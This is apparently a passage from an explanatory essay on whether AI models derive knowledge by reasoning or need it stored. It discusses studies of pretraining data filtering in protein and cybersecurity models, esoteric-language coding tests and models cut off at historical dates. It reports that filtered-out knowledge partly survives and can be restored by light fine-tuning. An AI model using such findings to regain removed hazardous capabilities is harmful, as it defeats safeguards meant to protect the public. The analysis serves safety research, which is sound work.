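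Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report figures that can be used in the formula for D, with greater model size in place of reasoning training. They trained models only on protein sequences, and left viral proteins out of the training data for the filtered models. They then scored how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, with 1 as a perfect score. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. D is therefore 0.125, or nearly two-thirds of the unfiltered models' gain on viral proteins.

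The filtered models gained the remaining third or so without seeing any viral proteins, though the 95% confidence interval for this share is 13% to 60%. Most of the difference also came from one family of viruses.

Model size is an imperfect proxy for reasoning ability, because a larger model also stores more of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance using well under 1% of the original training computation. A little fine-tuning can therefore teach a model new knowledge as well as bring out knowledge it already has.

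Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026, is the only large model with reasoning training in this group. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, hundreds of times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

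The failure rate doubled, but a model that had lost its knowledge of the subject would have done much worse. General coding and reasoning may be enough for most of the test, or the filter may have missed a lot. Ordinary programming text is full of bug reports, patches and warnings about misused memory, and a developer can't remove all of that without damaging the model's coding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien calls Moonshot's results "pretty weak".

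The result is also hard to reconcile with the targeted-training account. InternetUA reports that the filtered model still beat its predecessor. If Moonshot had trained that predecessor on security data, general improvement more than made up for losing that data. But Moonshot removed the text and the practice tasks together, so we can't tell how much of the 9.5 points is due to each. Asking both versions direct questions about security would show how much knowledge the filter had removed.

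### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Programming tests can also separate reasoning from knowledge, because researchers can set the same problem in a language the model has hardly seen. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python and 11 labelled as Shakespeare.

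The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the best result was by GPT-5.4, which solved nine (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It reached that score only when it could run its program and revise it up to five times. No model solved any of the problems in Whitespace.

The models had full documentation for each language in the prompt, so they had the facts they needed. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. But they lacked the fluency that comes from reading or writing thousands of programs. Three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning practice helped little in fields that pretraining had probably covered thinly.

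A shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation, though. Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many projects on GitHub as Befunge-98, but the models did better in Befunge-98. Esoteric languages are difficult by design, and most human programmers would struggle with them too. Sharma and Chopra mention an earlier study that used Pyth, a language derived from Python. In that study, examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, probably because the models could use what they knew about Python. A fairer test would use an invented language that is as easy as Python but looks nothing like it.

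These scores are also from early 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they could do much better here. An agent with a Python interpreter might also avoid the problem by writing a program that translates Python into Brainfuck, using reasoning to make up for missing fluency.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

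Several teams now train models only on text from before a chosen date. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has 7.24 billion weights. It learned from 54 billion tokens of English published before 1913, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish. GPT-1900 and the larger Talkie-1930 are named after their cut-offs. Such models must be trained from scratch, because a modern model fine-tuned on old books still has modern knowledge in its weights. For this reason, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, doesn't count one fine-tuned model as having a cut-off.

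These models are worse at predicting text from after their training cut-offs. TypewriterLM needs 30% more bits to encode text from after 1913 than text from before, and Talkie-1930 needs 41% more after its own cut-off. Some of the increase could be because the later text is harder to predict anyway, so the comparison needs a control model trained on text from both periods.

Such models are useful for testing what a model can learn from a few examples. Python appeared in 1991, so TypewriterLM can't have stored anything about it. If a researcher put a few short Python programs in the prompt and the model then wrote a different one that worked, it would have learned some programming from those examples. Copying an example with one word changed would be weak evidence of learning. Failure would also be weak evidence that models can't learn this way, because a model trained on so little text probably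 reasons poorly about everything.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis suggests this as a test of artificial general intelligence, but it would also give evidence on whether a model must have stored knowledge or can derive it by reasoning.

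Many of the ingredients existed in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws, so a model could check its theory against that orbit. Success would show that reasoning can produce knowledge nobody had written down, although the reasoning would still depend on a lot of stored physics and mathematics.

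The test would be hard to run fairly. Developers often use modern practice problems and reasoning traces from other models in post-training, and any of these could teach the model later physics. TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 have early enough cut-offs, but both are tiny by current standards.

### Ways round missing knowledge

A model can derive some kinds of knowledge it hasn't stored, but not others. Suppose a model has never read that a failing ignition coil can stop working when hot. If it knows that metal expands when heated, it could work out that a cracked wire inside the coil might lose contact as the engine warms up and regain it as the engine cools. But it couldn't work out from any amount of physics that 57.95 is the medical code for replacing a urinary catheter, because somebody simply chose that number. Zhao and colleagues expressed this limit mathematically.

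Much specialist knowledge is more like the coil than the code, because it can be derived from more general knowledge. A commenter on O'Brien's page argued against filtering on the grounds that a capable model could reconstruct a removed subject from general science. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to test this properly. D might be smaller for a stronger reasoner, because the filtered model could gain more by working things out.

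An agent can also experiment: if it doesn't know how a program handles an unusual input, it can run the program and see. Much of what Mythos Preview needed to know about its targets must have come from reading their code and running it. The account therefore requires a model to have stored only the general knowledge it needs to decide what to try and how to interpret the result, not every fact it uses.

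Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt works well for facts, as the open-book test shows, but less well for know-how. Documentation was not enough for the esoteric languages. Claude could design proteins with a long expert prompt, though, perhaps because the prompt relied on skills Claude already had, such as installing software and writing Python.

Searching can provide far more information than a prompt, as the much better protein-folding scores with databases showed. But a model needs some stored knowledge to choose what to search for and recognise a useful result. A mechanic who searches only for the make of car, for example, may miss the faulty coil that a search for "stalls when hot" could have identified. Searching also can't find information that nobody has published.

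O'Brien now thinks he underestimated this route. In 2025, he and his colleagues argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because a person could run the same searches. By autumn 2026, he was getting "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that automated his experiments, even though he already knew how to code. As agents improve, gaps in their stored knowledge hinder them less, so success at a job with web access is weak evidence of what a model has stored.
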